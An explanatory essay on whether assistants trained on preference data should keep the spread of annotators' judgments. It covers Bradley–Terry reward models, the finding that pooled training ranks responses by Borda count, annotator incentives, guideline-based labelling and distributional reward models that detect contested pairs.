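# The fragmentation objection: can one deployed model act on distributional preference labels?

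## Preference labels that record disagreement, and the objection to them

Developers train chat assistants partly on preference data, made up of many thousands of preference labels. Each label records which of two responses to the same question a person thought was better. People often disagree, and developers usually keep only one winner per pair. Some researchers would rather keep the whole spread of judgments, for instance that 65% of people chose one answer and 35% the other.

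The main objection to labels that record disagreement is practical. An assistant has to give each user one answer, and a divided label does not determine which one. It may also give the assistant less to learn from. "The fragmentation objection" is a descriptive name for these two complaints.

### From a comparison to an assistant

The method took its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and chose the behaviour they preferred. Most people can recognise a good backflip, for example, though nobody knows how to write a formula for one. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the contractors' choices, and trained the software agent to behave in ways that this network scored highly. The network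 scored most of the agent's behaviour, so people had to judge less than 1% of it.

Five years later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of its responses to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise choices, and the team used these to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they adjusted the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The result is a policy, a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

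Both teams linked scores to choices through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the scores so that the predicted chances fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The score depends only on the prompt and the response, not on who judged the response or who will read it.

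### The meat example

An invented case makes the rest easier to follow. A user asks, "Is it wrong to eat meat?", and the assistant has three candidate answers. Answer P argues that it is wrong, answer Q argues that it is not, and answer R sets out both sides without choosing. Suppose the annotators (the people who supply the labels) fall into four groups:

| Share of annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
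|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | P | R | Q |
| 15% | P | Q | R |
| 35% | Q | R | P |
| 20% | R | P | Q |

The groups that rank P above Q total 65% (30 + 15 + 20). The groups that rank R above P total 55% (35 + 20), and those that rank Q above R total 50% (15 + 35), so Q and R tie.

P is the most common favourite, with 45% against 35% for Q and 20% for R, but a majority would rather read R than P.

### Hard, soft and annotator-level labels

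A hard label keeps only the winner, usually by majority vote. For P against Q the hard label is P, as it would be if all the annotators had agreed. For R against P it is R. Q against R has no majority, so the label depends on a convention for breaking ties. If ties go to R, R beats both P and Q. If ties go to Q, the three labels form a cycle in which P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P.

Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labeled each pair in MultiPref, a public collection of 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts disagree on 50.1% of items, so an expert "majority" label depends on a tie-breaking rule for about half the collection.

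A distributional label records the shares themselves, here 65% and 35%. It becomes a soft label when developers use those shares directly as the training target. The standard training procedure needs no new mathematics for this. Christiano and colleagues already stored each judgment as a distribution over two clips, with all the weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the person called them equal. Only these values occurred because each entry held one person's judgment, but the same formula works for a 65–35 split.

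Annotator-level labels also record which annotator chose what. A developer can compute the shares from these labels but cannot recover the labels from the shares. In a different invented population, 15% rank P, Q, R; 20% rank P, R, Q; 10% rank Q, P, R; 25% rank Q, R, P; and 30% rank R, P, Q. The pairwise shares are still 65%, 55% and 50%, but the favourites now split 35% for P, 35% for Q and 30% for R, so 50% more people than before want the balanced answer most. A developer with only soft labels could not tell these two populations apart.

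Few preference datasets keep labels at this level of detail. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons, so they could not see where their contractors would have disagreed on those. The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), is meant to capture differences. The researchers told its 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to judge by their own opinion rather than an external rubric.

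The case for keeping the spread of labels starts from the idea that much of it is not error. Plank (2022) named this phenomenon in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because disagreement implies that the views cannot all hold, whereas often several answers are plausible, and she distinguishes it from mistakes such as lapses of attention. Her argument covers language data in general. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, extend it to preference data, where they think it matters more because these data determine which values an assistant learns. They want developers to preserve variation as an end in itself (a *Selbstzweck*), even where it does not improve a model's performance, and they call for the release of annotator-level labels.

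### The objection

Suppose a developer accepts all of this and records that 65% prefer P to Q. A user then asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. The assistant has to give a single response, which could be P, Q, R or something else, and the label does not determine which.

A language model can represent a spread of opinion, since its policy is a set of probabilities and could give P to some users and Q to others in any proportion. The trouble is that each user still gets one response, and someone who reads P gains nothing from another user getting Q. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, using social choice theory, the study of how groups turn many preferences into one decision. They argue that a deployed system works like a voting rule because, for any given input, it selects one outcome from everything it could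 have produced.

Researchers who care about disagreement accept much of this. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, worked on classifiers that flag toxic comments. They complain that a model trained on label distributions does not reveal who disagrees or why, "so we cannot readily act on it". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some settings require a single decision, as when a court must issue one binding ruling. They suggest recording the dissent beside the decision, as courts do. That works for a judgment, which people read in full, but it is less clear what it would mean for a two-sentence reply on a phone.

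The dilution objection is a separate complaint that plural labels weaken the training signal. If a hard label marks P as the winner over Q, the reward model's error on that pair keeps shrinking however large the gap between their scores grows. With a soft label of 65–35, the error is smallest at a gap of about 0.62 and rises beyond it. The best gap is 0.20 for R against P and zero for Q against R. Gaps this small give only a weak training signal to a policy that learns by seeking higher scores.

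Distributional labels also raise concerns about cost and noise. At four labels per pair, the same budget covers a quarter as many pairs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) points out that differences between labellers come from ambiguous items and simple mistakes as well as from divergent readings, so some of the 35% who chose Q may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists difficulties with modelling each annotator separately, including skewed data when many annotators take part and the expense of training a model for each.

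The main question is whether a small gap is a weak signal or an accurate one. If the public splits 65–35, a reward model that treats P as the overwhelming favourite greatly overstates the preference for it. There is also some experimental evidence against dilution. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) compares ways to handle disagreement and reports that training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, against 0.158 for majority vote. But toxicity is only one outcome, and averaging the ratings did nearly as well (0.229), so the result favours using all the ratings more than it favours keeping them separate.

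### The reply

Defenders of plural labels answer that using a single label also means choosing between people, only earlier and without a record of the choice. When a developer reduces a 65–35 split to "P", the preference of the 35% drops out of the data before training begins. Gordon and colleagues make this argument about classifiers. They say that majority voting already resolves disagreement, but implicitly, and that because no classifier can please every user, "we have to make a choice". They add that training on every individual label does not remove the problem, because the model still lowers its error most by predicting the opinions of the largest group. Bachmann and colleagues observe that assistants trained on human comparisons also settle disagreement only implicitly.

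Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of their contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, and wrote that no one can train a system "aligned to everyone's preferences at once".

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the mix of people whose predicted votes would decide whether a comment counted as toxic. The panels they chose were far more diverse than the original pool of annotators and changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

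Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, studied assistant responses using a setup similar to the meat example. They generated three responses to each of 107 prompts on contested Malaysian topics. One was meant to agree, one to disagree and one to give a balanced view, though the responses did not always come out that way. Three participants judged each response acceptable or not. In 79% of prompts, at least two of the three judges accepted more than one response, so picking a single winner would have discarded a response that most of them accepted.

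The figure reflects how readily people accept several answers to the same question. Participants accepted about 65% of all responses, and if they had approved responses at random at that rate, roughly 80% of prompts would still have had more than one answer with majority approval. To support the stronger claim that the discarded answers express coherent points of view, Chua and colleagues have to rely on the reasons participants wrote down.

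The reply works well against the complaint that a distribution does not determine an answer. Hard labels do not determine one neutrally either, and a developer who keeps the distribution can still take a majority vote later, or make a different decision for a different product. The reply does not answer the dilution objection, because a hidden choice can still give a clean training signal. It also does not settle how to answer the user who asked about meat.

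There are several things the assistant could do for that user:

- It could give everyone the same answer, which a developer selects with an aggregation rule, meaning any procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or score.
- It could vary its answer at random so that P, Q and R appear as often as people favour them, which Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, call distributional pluralism.
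- It could hedge, with a non-committal or middle answer that avoids taking a side.
- It could ask what the user wants to know, or decline to give a view.
- It could give an Overton answer, one response that sets out the range of reasonable views, as R tries to do.
- It could let the user or the operator (the business that deploys it) choose a perspective and answer faithfully from there, an ability known as steerability.
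- It could personalize, and give P to one user and Q to another because of what it knows or infers about each of them.

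## How ordinary training chooses between people without saying so

If an assistant gives everyone the same answer, something has to determine which answer that is. Developers seldom choose an aggregation rule openly. They pool the comparisons, fit a reward model and train the assistant to score well on it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that this procedure implicitly applies a voting rule, because a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on many people's pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. This result is the best support for the reply that ordinary labels already choose between people, because it identifies the rule they use.

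### The theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgment but never reaches the reward model, such as the day of the week, the criterion the annotator had in mind or, most important here, the annotator's identity. When two people with opposite views judge the same pair of responses, each response wins once in the data, and the model still has to fit a single score to each.

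The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the candidates:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{b \in A} p(a, b)$$

Here A is the set of candidate responses and p(a, b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Ties count as one half, as does comparing a response with itself. By Theorem 3.1, the reward model scores a above b exactly when BC(a) > BC(b). This assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each response any score.

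The proof is easier to follow with chess in mind. Training moves each score up or down until no small change reduces the error. At that point the wins that the model predicts for a response, added up over its opponents, equal the wins it actually got:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(c))}} = \sum_{c \neq a} p(a, c)$$

If the model predicted too few wins for a, a higher score would fit the data better, and training would not have stopped there. Suppose a had more actual wins than b but an equal or lower score. A response with a lower score has a lower predicted chance of beating every opponent, so a's predicted wins could not exceed b's, and predicted wins could not match actual wins for both. The response with more wins must therefore have the higher score. In a chess tournament where everyone plays everyone, ratings of this kind rank the players by points.

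(The published proof includes a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the order unchanged.) *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. It also gives a version of the theorem that covers any way of drawing the pairs.

### Who wins in the meat example

The table gives the share of annotators who prefer each answer to each opponent, then two Borda counts. In the first count, the three answers are equally common as opponents. In the second, 45% of opponents are P, 10% are Q and 45% are R.

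| Answer | Against P | Against Q | Against R | Borda count, equal mix | Borda count, 45/10/45 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 65% | 45% | 0.533 | 0.493 |
| Q | 35% | 50% | 50% | 0.450 | 0.433 |
| R | 55% | 50% | 50% | 0.517 | 0.523 |

With an equal mix, P wins. It is also the most common first choice, but 55% of the annotators would rather read R than P. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these shares gives scores of about 0.13 for P, 0.07 for R and −0.20 for Q. The model therefore predicts that 52% of people would choose P over R, reversing the majority preference. More data would not correct this, because no three scores can reproduce all three shares.

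With the second mix, R wins. The annotators' preferences are the same, and only the frequency of each answer in the comparisons has changed. P's Borda count comes from beating Q, so when Q is rare, P's loss to R matters more. P finishes ahead of R only if Q makes up more than a quarter of the opponents.

Developers usually sample candidate responses from a language model, so the mix depends on what that model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues point out that such models often give the same answer in many wordings, and that the number of wordings can affect how the reward model ranks answers. Suppose the candidates are P, Q and R, one of each. Adding one paraphrase of R ties P and R, and adding two puts R ahead. Two paraphrases of P would also make P lose, because each gives R another opponent that it beats 55 to 45. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers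 that resemble many others, but someone must then decide when two answers count as similar.

Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win. R then comes first, unless the developer breaks ties in favour of Q, in which case the majority labels form a cycle and Copeland's rule has no winner.

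So the same annotators can end up with P or R, depending on the sampling, the paraphrases and whether anyone took a majority vote first. An engineer could make all of these choices without thinking of them as decisions about whose view of meat should prevail. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* concludes more generally that every objective for learning from preferences defines a collective decision rule, whether or not its designers intended one.

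### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with clearer consequences. A company builds a chatbot to help high school students apply to college and trains it on customers' feedback. In some comparisons, customers choose whether to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms students who needed to know about the grant to see how they could afford college.

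A comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. If 80% of customers are high-income, the response with grant information loses 80 to 20 whether the other 20% find it mildly useful or cannot go to college without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the average benefit of a response from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

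Another known weakness of Borda count is that it can pass over an answer that a majority prefers to each rival. In one of their constructed cases, 60% of people prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c, but 90% prefer b to c. Borda count ranks b first, with 0.60 against 0.57 for a, because b beats c by a much wider margin than a does.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from the rule. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours breadth of acceptance over depth of support. It tends to pick the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which some options had an agreed value, while the others were worth either a lot or nothing, depending on a hidden coin flip. The reward model closely followed Borda count and scored the divisive options lower, even though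 their average value was higher.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that each response can be scored independently, but a real reward model scores them all with one set of shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report that this can break even the most basic guarantee of a voting rule. Every annotator can prefer one response to another while the fitted model ranks them the other way. Ge and colleagues first constructed such cases for simple linear reward models. So real training probably approximates Borda count, with some errors that no sensible voting rule would make. This hardly helps the case for ordinary labels, since a rule that makes errors still chooses between people.

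Some assistants in use may not follow Borda count and override majorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the data contain the whole population's preference shares for every pair, but many real datasets, including InstructGPT's, have one judgment on most pairs. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that training respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

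### Incentives to misreport

If training combines annotators' preferences as a Borda count would, annotators may gain by misreporting them, a familiar result about Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point to.

In the meat example, P wins when the three answers are equally common as opponents. Suppose 20% of annotators rank R first, P second and Q last, and half of them, a tenth of all annotators, claim to prefer Q to P. The share who report preferring P to Q falls from 65% to 55%, which lowers P's Borda count to 0.500 and raises Q's to 0.483. R's count stays at 0.517, so R now wins. These annotators got their favourite answer by lying about a comparison that did not involve it. The tactic is risky, because if the whole 20% lied, Q would tie with R and these annotators might get the answer they like least.

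Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat a false report as a harm that one person imposes on the others. They look for strategyproof procedures, in which nobody can gain by misreporting. In their model, the assistant always chooses between two responses, and each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features of those responses. One strategyproof procedure holds a separate vote on each choice and counts only which side each person takes, so exaggerating has no effect. Another, random dictatorship, picks a person by lot and follows their preferences. Ordinary pooled training becomes a random dictatorship in the noiseless limit if each annotator's weight is the same on every question.

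This is a small point in favour of majority labels, at least when there are only two options. With three, annotators may benefit from misreporting their preferences. In the meat example, annotators who rank P first and R second could falsely claim to prefer Q to R. This would create a cycle, and R would no longer be the clear winner under Copeland's rule.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes judging a candidate policy by its median value across annotators, since one person's exaggeration has little effect on the median. This makes the procedure approximately strategyproof, but there is an inherent trade-off between removing annotators' incentive to lie and training the policy that serves them best.

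These results concern incentives and don't show that annotators actually lie. A contractor working through a queue of comparisons has little to gain from lying. Users who rate answers in a live product may care more about the outcome, particularly on a topic like meat, and an organised group of them could do what the 10% did above.

### What people accept

The evidence about real annotators is weaker than the theory. The Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues had only 20 participants, and, as noted earlier, its main figure of 79% is about what random approval would produce. On a stricter test, all three raters accepted more than one response for 23 of the 107 prompts (21.5%), which is also close to the roughly 18% expected from random approval.

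The individual cases are more persuasive than the totals. One prompt concerned the use of Malay in a private company. All three raters accepted a practical answer about corporate life, and two also accepted an answer about the tension between national identity and business communication. A developer who kept only the top answer would discard the second, although most of the raters accepted it.

Chua and colleagues also report that picking a single winner distorts which responses look popular. The responses in positions A, B and C had majority support on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively, but won on 57, 36 and 14. However, 44 of the prompts had no unique top response, so the winner there depended on how the researchers broke ties. If they favoured the first response listed, that could account for much of A's lead.

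Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model or an assistant, so their study cannot show what training would do with these judgments. They present it as a diagnostic exercise, not as an estimate of Malaysian opinion.

Developers also choose between people when they hire annotators. *Whose Gold?* examined the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and the experts picked opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Both groups' labels ranked six AI models in the same order, since the differences largely cancelled out in the averages. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, where the differences cancel out less, but the study did not train one to test the effect.

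### Do plural labels choose better?

The reply shows that ordinary training favors some people's preferences over others', but this does not imply that developers should use plural labels.

The same theorem applies to soft labels. A reward model trained on a 65–35 target for P against Q minimises the same error, up to a constant factor, as one trained on 65 separate judgments for P and 35 for Q. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) restates the proof starting from the shares of annotators, which are what soft labels record. A developer who switches from majority labels to soft labels therefore replaces Copeland's rule with Borda count. In the meat example, with an equal mix and the tie left to R, that switch changes the winner from R, the balanced answer, to P, a one-sided answer that 55% of annotators like less than R.

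Soft labels would not help the low-income students either, because the company's data already contained the 80–20 split and the reward model fitted it correctly.

The spread does let a developer choose again. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that developers can compute several voting rules, including Copeland's, from the pairwise shares, so a developer who has kept the shares can compare the winners before settling on one. Some rules need more than the shares. Electing the most common first choice, for instance, requires annotator-level labels. Someone still has to decide which rule is right, because no kind of label can determine that.

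### The case for a stated guideline

The reply is strongest against developers who pool opinions and call the result human preference, and much weaker against those who write down what counts as a better answer and ask annotators to apply it.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to collect labels on subjective questions. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own views, like a detailed survey. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it. Röttger and colleagues do not think either is better in general, but they criticize datasets whose creators chose neither, because the labels then neither show clearly what people believe nor apply one view consistently. Pooled preference data with loose instructions fits that description rather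 well.

They tested the difference on 200 Twitter posts with 60 annotators in three equal groups. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the second with only a short definition. The table gives each group's average agreement and Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

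| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators agreed much more when they had detailed guidelines, while a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. This shows that a developer can get annotators to apply a rule they might not have chosen, so a single label per item mostly reflects the rule and not the person who judged it. The higher agreement does not show that the guidelines drew the line in the right place, since people can agree on how to apply a bad rule.

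In the meat example, a developer could instruct annotators to prefer, on contested moral questions, the response that sets out the main positions without endorsing one. Annotators who followed the instruction would choose R over both P and Q, regardless of their own diets. R would then win under both Borda count and Copeland's rule, no matter how the developer sampled the pairs or how many paraphrases appeared. A user who thinks the assistant should take a side could object to the written rule.

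Single labels are also cheaper when everyone applies the same rule. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing the range of opinion on each item takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, and cite a study that used 641 annotators for only 15 examples. Writing the guidelines does take expert knowledge and repeated revision. But when annotators share a rule, their disagreement shows that one of them has made a mistake or that the guideline is unclear, and the developer can fix either. A company that has to enforce one content policy across a whole platform may value this predictability more than a record of what its annotators think.

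Writing a guideline still means choosing between people. Röttger and colleagues warn that the writers must decide which belief to encode, and that they can disregard minority views if the people who hold them are not involved. A guideline also cannot cover every case. The rule about contested questions does not help an annotator compare P with Q, because both take a side. Annotators would fall back on their own opinions there, and the 65–35 split would return.

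It can also be hard to tell from the labels where this has happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item. The exception it mentions is an antisemitism detection project that required annotators to specify the guideline that applied. Without such a record, outsiders can read and dispute the rules, but they cannot check whether a particular label came from the rules or from the annotator's own view.

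## What annotators disagree about, and whether a reward model can record it

Whether the spread of judgments is worth keeping depends partly on its cause. If annotators split 65–35 because a third of them clicked carelessly, a developer loses little by dropping the minority's labels. If they split because they want different things, those labels contain information the assistant could use. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in two preference datasets, then tested whether a reward model can learn which pairs divide people.

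### What divides annotators

In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses and recorded whether the better one was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, so the difference between two scores shows how strong a preference is. Zhang and colleagues included the examples with the most disagreement, which HelpSteer2's main release had left out. They counted a pair as contested if annotators picked different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference, which was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

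They read samples of the contested pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The shares below add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

| Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How long and detailed the answer should be | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Which reasonable reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
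| Errors | How much a false or garbled passage matters, if they notice it | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which poem, story or style is better | 14% | 22% |
| Two refusals | Which way of declining is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | How cautious to be | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much the reader already knows | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Capabilities | Whether the assistant should say it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |

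Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of disagreements involve matters such as verbosity, complexity or how to read an unclear request. Errors contribute to a minority of disagreements, though in HelpSteer2 that minority is about a quarter of contested pairs. Any of these figures could be off by several points, because the samples had at most 150 pairs from each collection. The mix also depends on the prompts. Disputes over safety, or over which of two refusals is better, are common in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample, probably because MultiPref includes prompts from a collection about harmful requests.

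"Errors" here means mistakes in the responses. The categories don't cover annotators who were tired or careless, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) studied the annotators directly. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and they had to move a mouse over blurred text to read it. Agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Annotators who went back and forth between the two responses were more likely to disagree with the others, which suggests that some of the disagreement reflects hesitation rather than settled taste. People often skipped the ends of responses, but annotators who disagreed had read about as much of the text as those who agreed (57% and 58% of words), so skimming does not seem to explain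 much of the disagreement.

### Different causes need different behaviour

Disagreements about length and layout are the easiest to handle. One user can get a 50-word answer and another a 350-word answer without either losing anything, so the assistant can adapt to each person or follow an instruction to be brief. When a request is unclear, annotators disagree because they have guessed differently at what the user meant. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user asks the assistant to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the assistant describes itself as a server, while in the other it displays a command prompt and waits. The user knows which they wanted, so the assistant can ask, or cover both readings.

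Refusals are different because other people may bear the consequences. If the assistant explained something dangerous to everyone who preferred an explanation, there would be little point in refusing anyone. One rule for all users makes more sense, and Zhang and colleagues mention a strict version, which is to refuse if any users think the assistant should. Errors don't call for pluralism, because an answer that names the wrong algorithm is wrong even for the annotators who liked it.

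Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguish prompts that allow several correct answers from pairs of responses that people can hardly tell apart. In the second case, a divided label does no harm because either response will do.

A distributional label doesn't show which of these cases applies, because a 65–35 split over a poem looks the same as one over a false claim. To choose the right behaviour, a developer also needs the reason for each vote. Collecting reasons need not be expensive. De Langis and colleagues simply asked people after each choice whether the response was more helpful, more accurate, more concise or less harmful.

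The fragmentation objection is most troubling for questions like whether it is wrong to eat meat. None of the ten causes of disagreement is a difference of moral or political opinion, although some such differences probably fall under safety or refusals. Annotators in these collections disagree most often about how long an answer should be, and an assistant can fairly easily give different people answers of different lengths.

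### Single scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models from a small open language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on majority labels and others on every annotator's label. They tested the models on about 500 new pairs from each collection. The table shows how decisive the models were, measured as the average probability they gave that a person would prefer the response they scored higher. A value of 0.50 would mean no preference.

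| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

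On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as decisive about contested pairs as about agreed ones. Training on every label lowered the predicted probability for the winning response in contested pairs to 0.66, which is sensible when three of four annotators take the same side. But the probability for agreed pairs fell by about as much, to 0.67, although no annotator had voted against the winner. The models trained on HelpSteer2 separated the two kinds of pairs slightly better, with a difference of 0.03 or 0.04.

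All the models were less decisive about ties. They had apparently learned to recognise when people don't much mind which response they get, but not when people have strong, opposing preferences.

One difficulty is that the Bradley–Terry model gives each response only one score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that such a model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A small gap can therefore mean either that annotators were indifferent or that they were sharply divided.

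### Giving each response a distribution

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model outputs a range of scores for each response to represent how much different people would value it.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network produces two numbers for each response. The mean, μ, is the average value that people place on the response, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how far their valuations spread around it. (The variance is σ squared.) The method assumes that valuations follow a bell curve, and that how much someone values A is unrelated to how much they value B. The chance that a random person prefers A to B is then

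$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The loss for a comparison that A won is the negative logarithm of this chance, so training raises the predicted chance of whatever people chose. A large σ allows a large difference in means to coexist with a divided vote.

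Zhang and colleagues kept the two numbers but changed the training to use the strength of each preference. They take the difference between a person's valuations of A and B and turn it into a label. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything above 1.5 as a significant preference for A, with the same boundaries in reverse for B. The model can then predict what share of annotators will give each label. Suppose the average difference is 0.5 in favour of A:

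| Label | Predicted share if the differences have σ = 0.5 | Predicted share if the differences have σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | 0% | 16% |

The average preference is the same in both columns, but only the wider distribution predicts strong preferences on both sides. Training compares these predictions with the shares that annotators actually gave, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

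$$\sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

Here q is the share of annotators who chose label k and p is the predicted share. The loss is zero when the two match. Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that valuations of A and B are unrelated. In training, they assumed a stronger correlation between the two valuations when more annotators called the pair a tie.

A categorical reward model assigns a probability to each of several fixed values instead of assuming a bell curve. This matters when opinion has two peaks. If half of the annotators rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, a bell curve puts most of them near 3, a rating nobody gave. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained their categorical model only on comparisons. It computes the probability that answer A beats answer B by adding the probabilities of every combination of values in which A's is higher, with ties counting as half. Zhang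 and colleagues trained theirs directly on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, again with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

None of these models record who holds which view. For the meat question, a good distributional model could learn that some people love answer P and others dislike it, and the same for Q. It would not record that most people who love P dislike Q, which an assistant would need to know to give each group the answer it prefers.

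### How well the models detect disagreement

Zhang and colleagues used two measures. Preference accuracy is how often the model gives the higher score to the response an annotator chose. It can't reach 100%, because annotators disagree and the test counts all of their labels. AUROC measures how well the model separates contested pairs from agreed ones. It is the probability that the model ranks a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance.

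For the single-score models, a small gap between scores marked a pair as contested. The mean-and-variance models also used σ. The categorical model multiplied the predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5, which gives a high result only if both probabilities are substantial.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
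| Single score, every label | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on who won | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on strength of preference | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Categorical, trained on ratings | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The single-score models did slightly worse than chance at detecting contested pairs. Two large public reward models also scored below chance on MultiPref, with AUROCs of 0.494 and 0.400. The better distributional models reached 0.58 to 0.65 with about the same preference accuracy as the single-score models. This supports the view that a reward model can record some disagreement without becoming less accurate at predicting which response annotators prefer. The original training method, which uses only the winner of each comparison, improved detection slightly, but its preference accuracy was close to chance.

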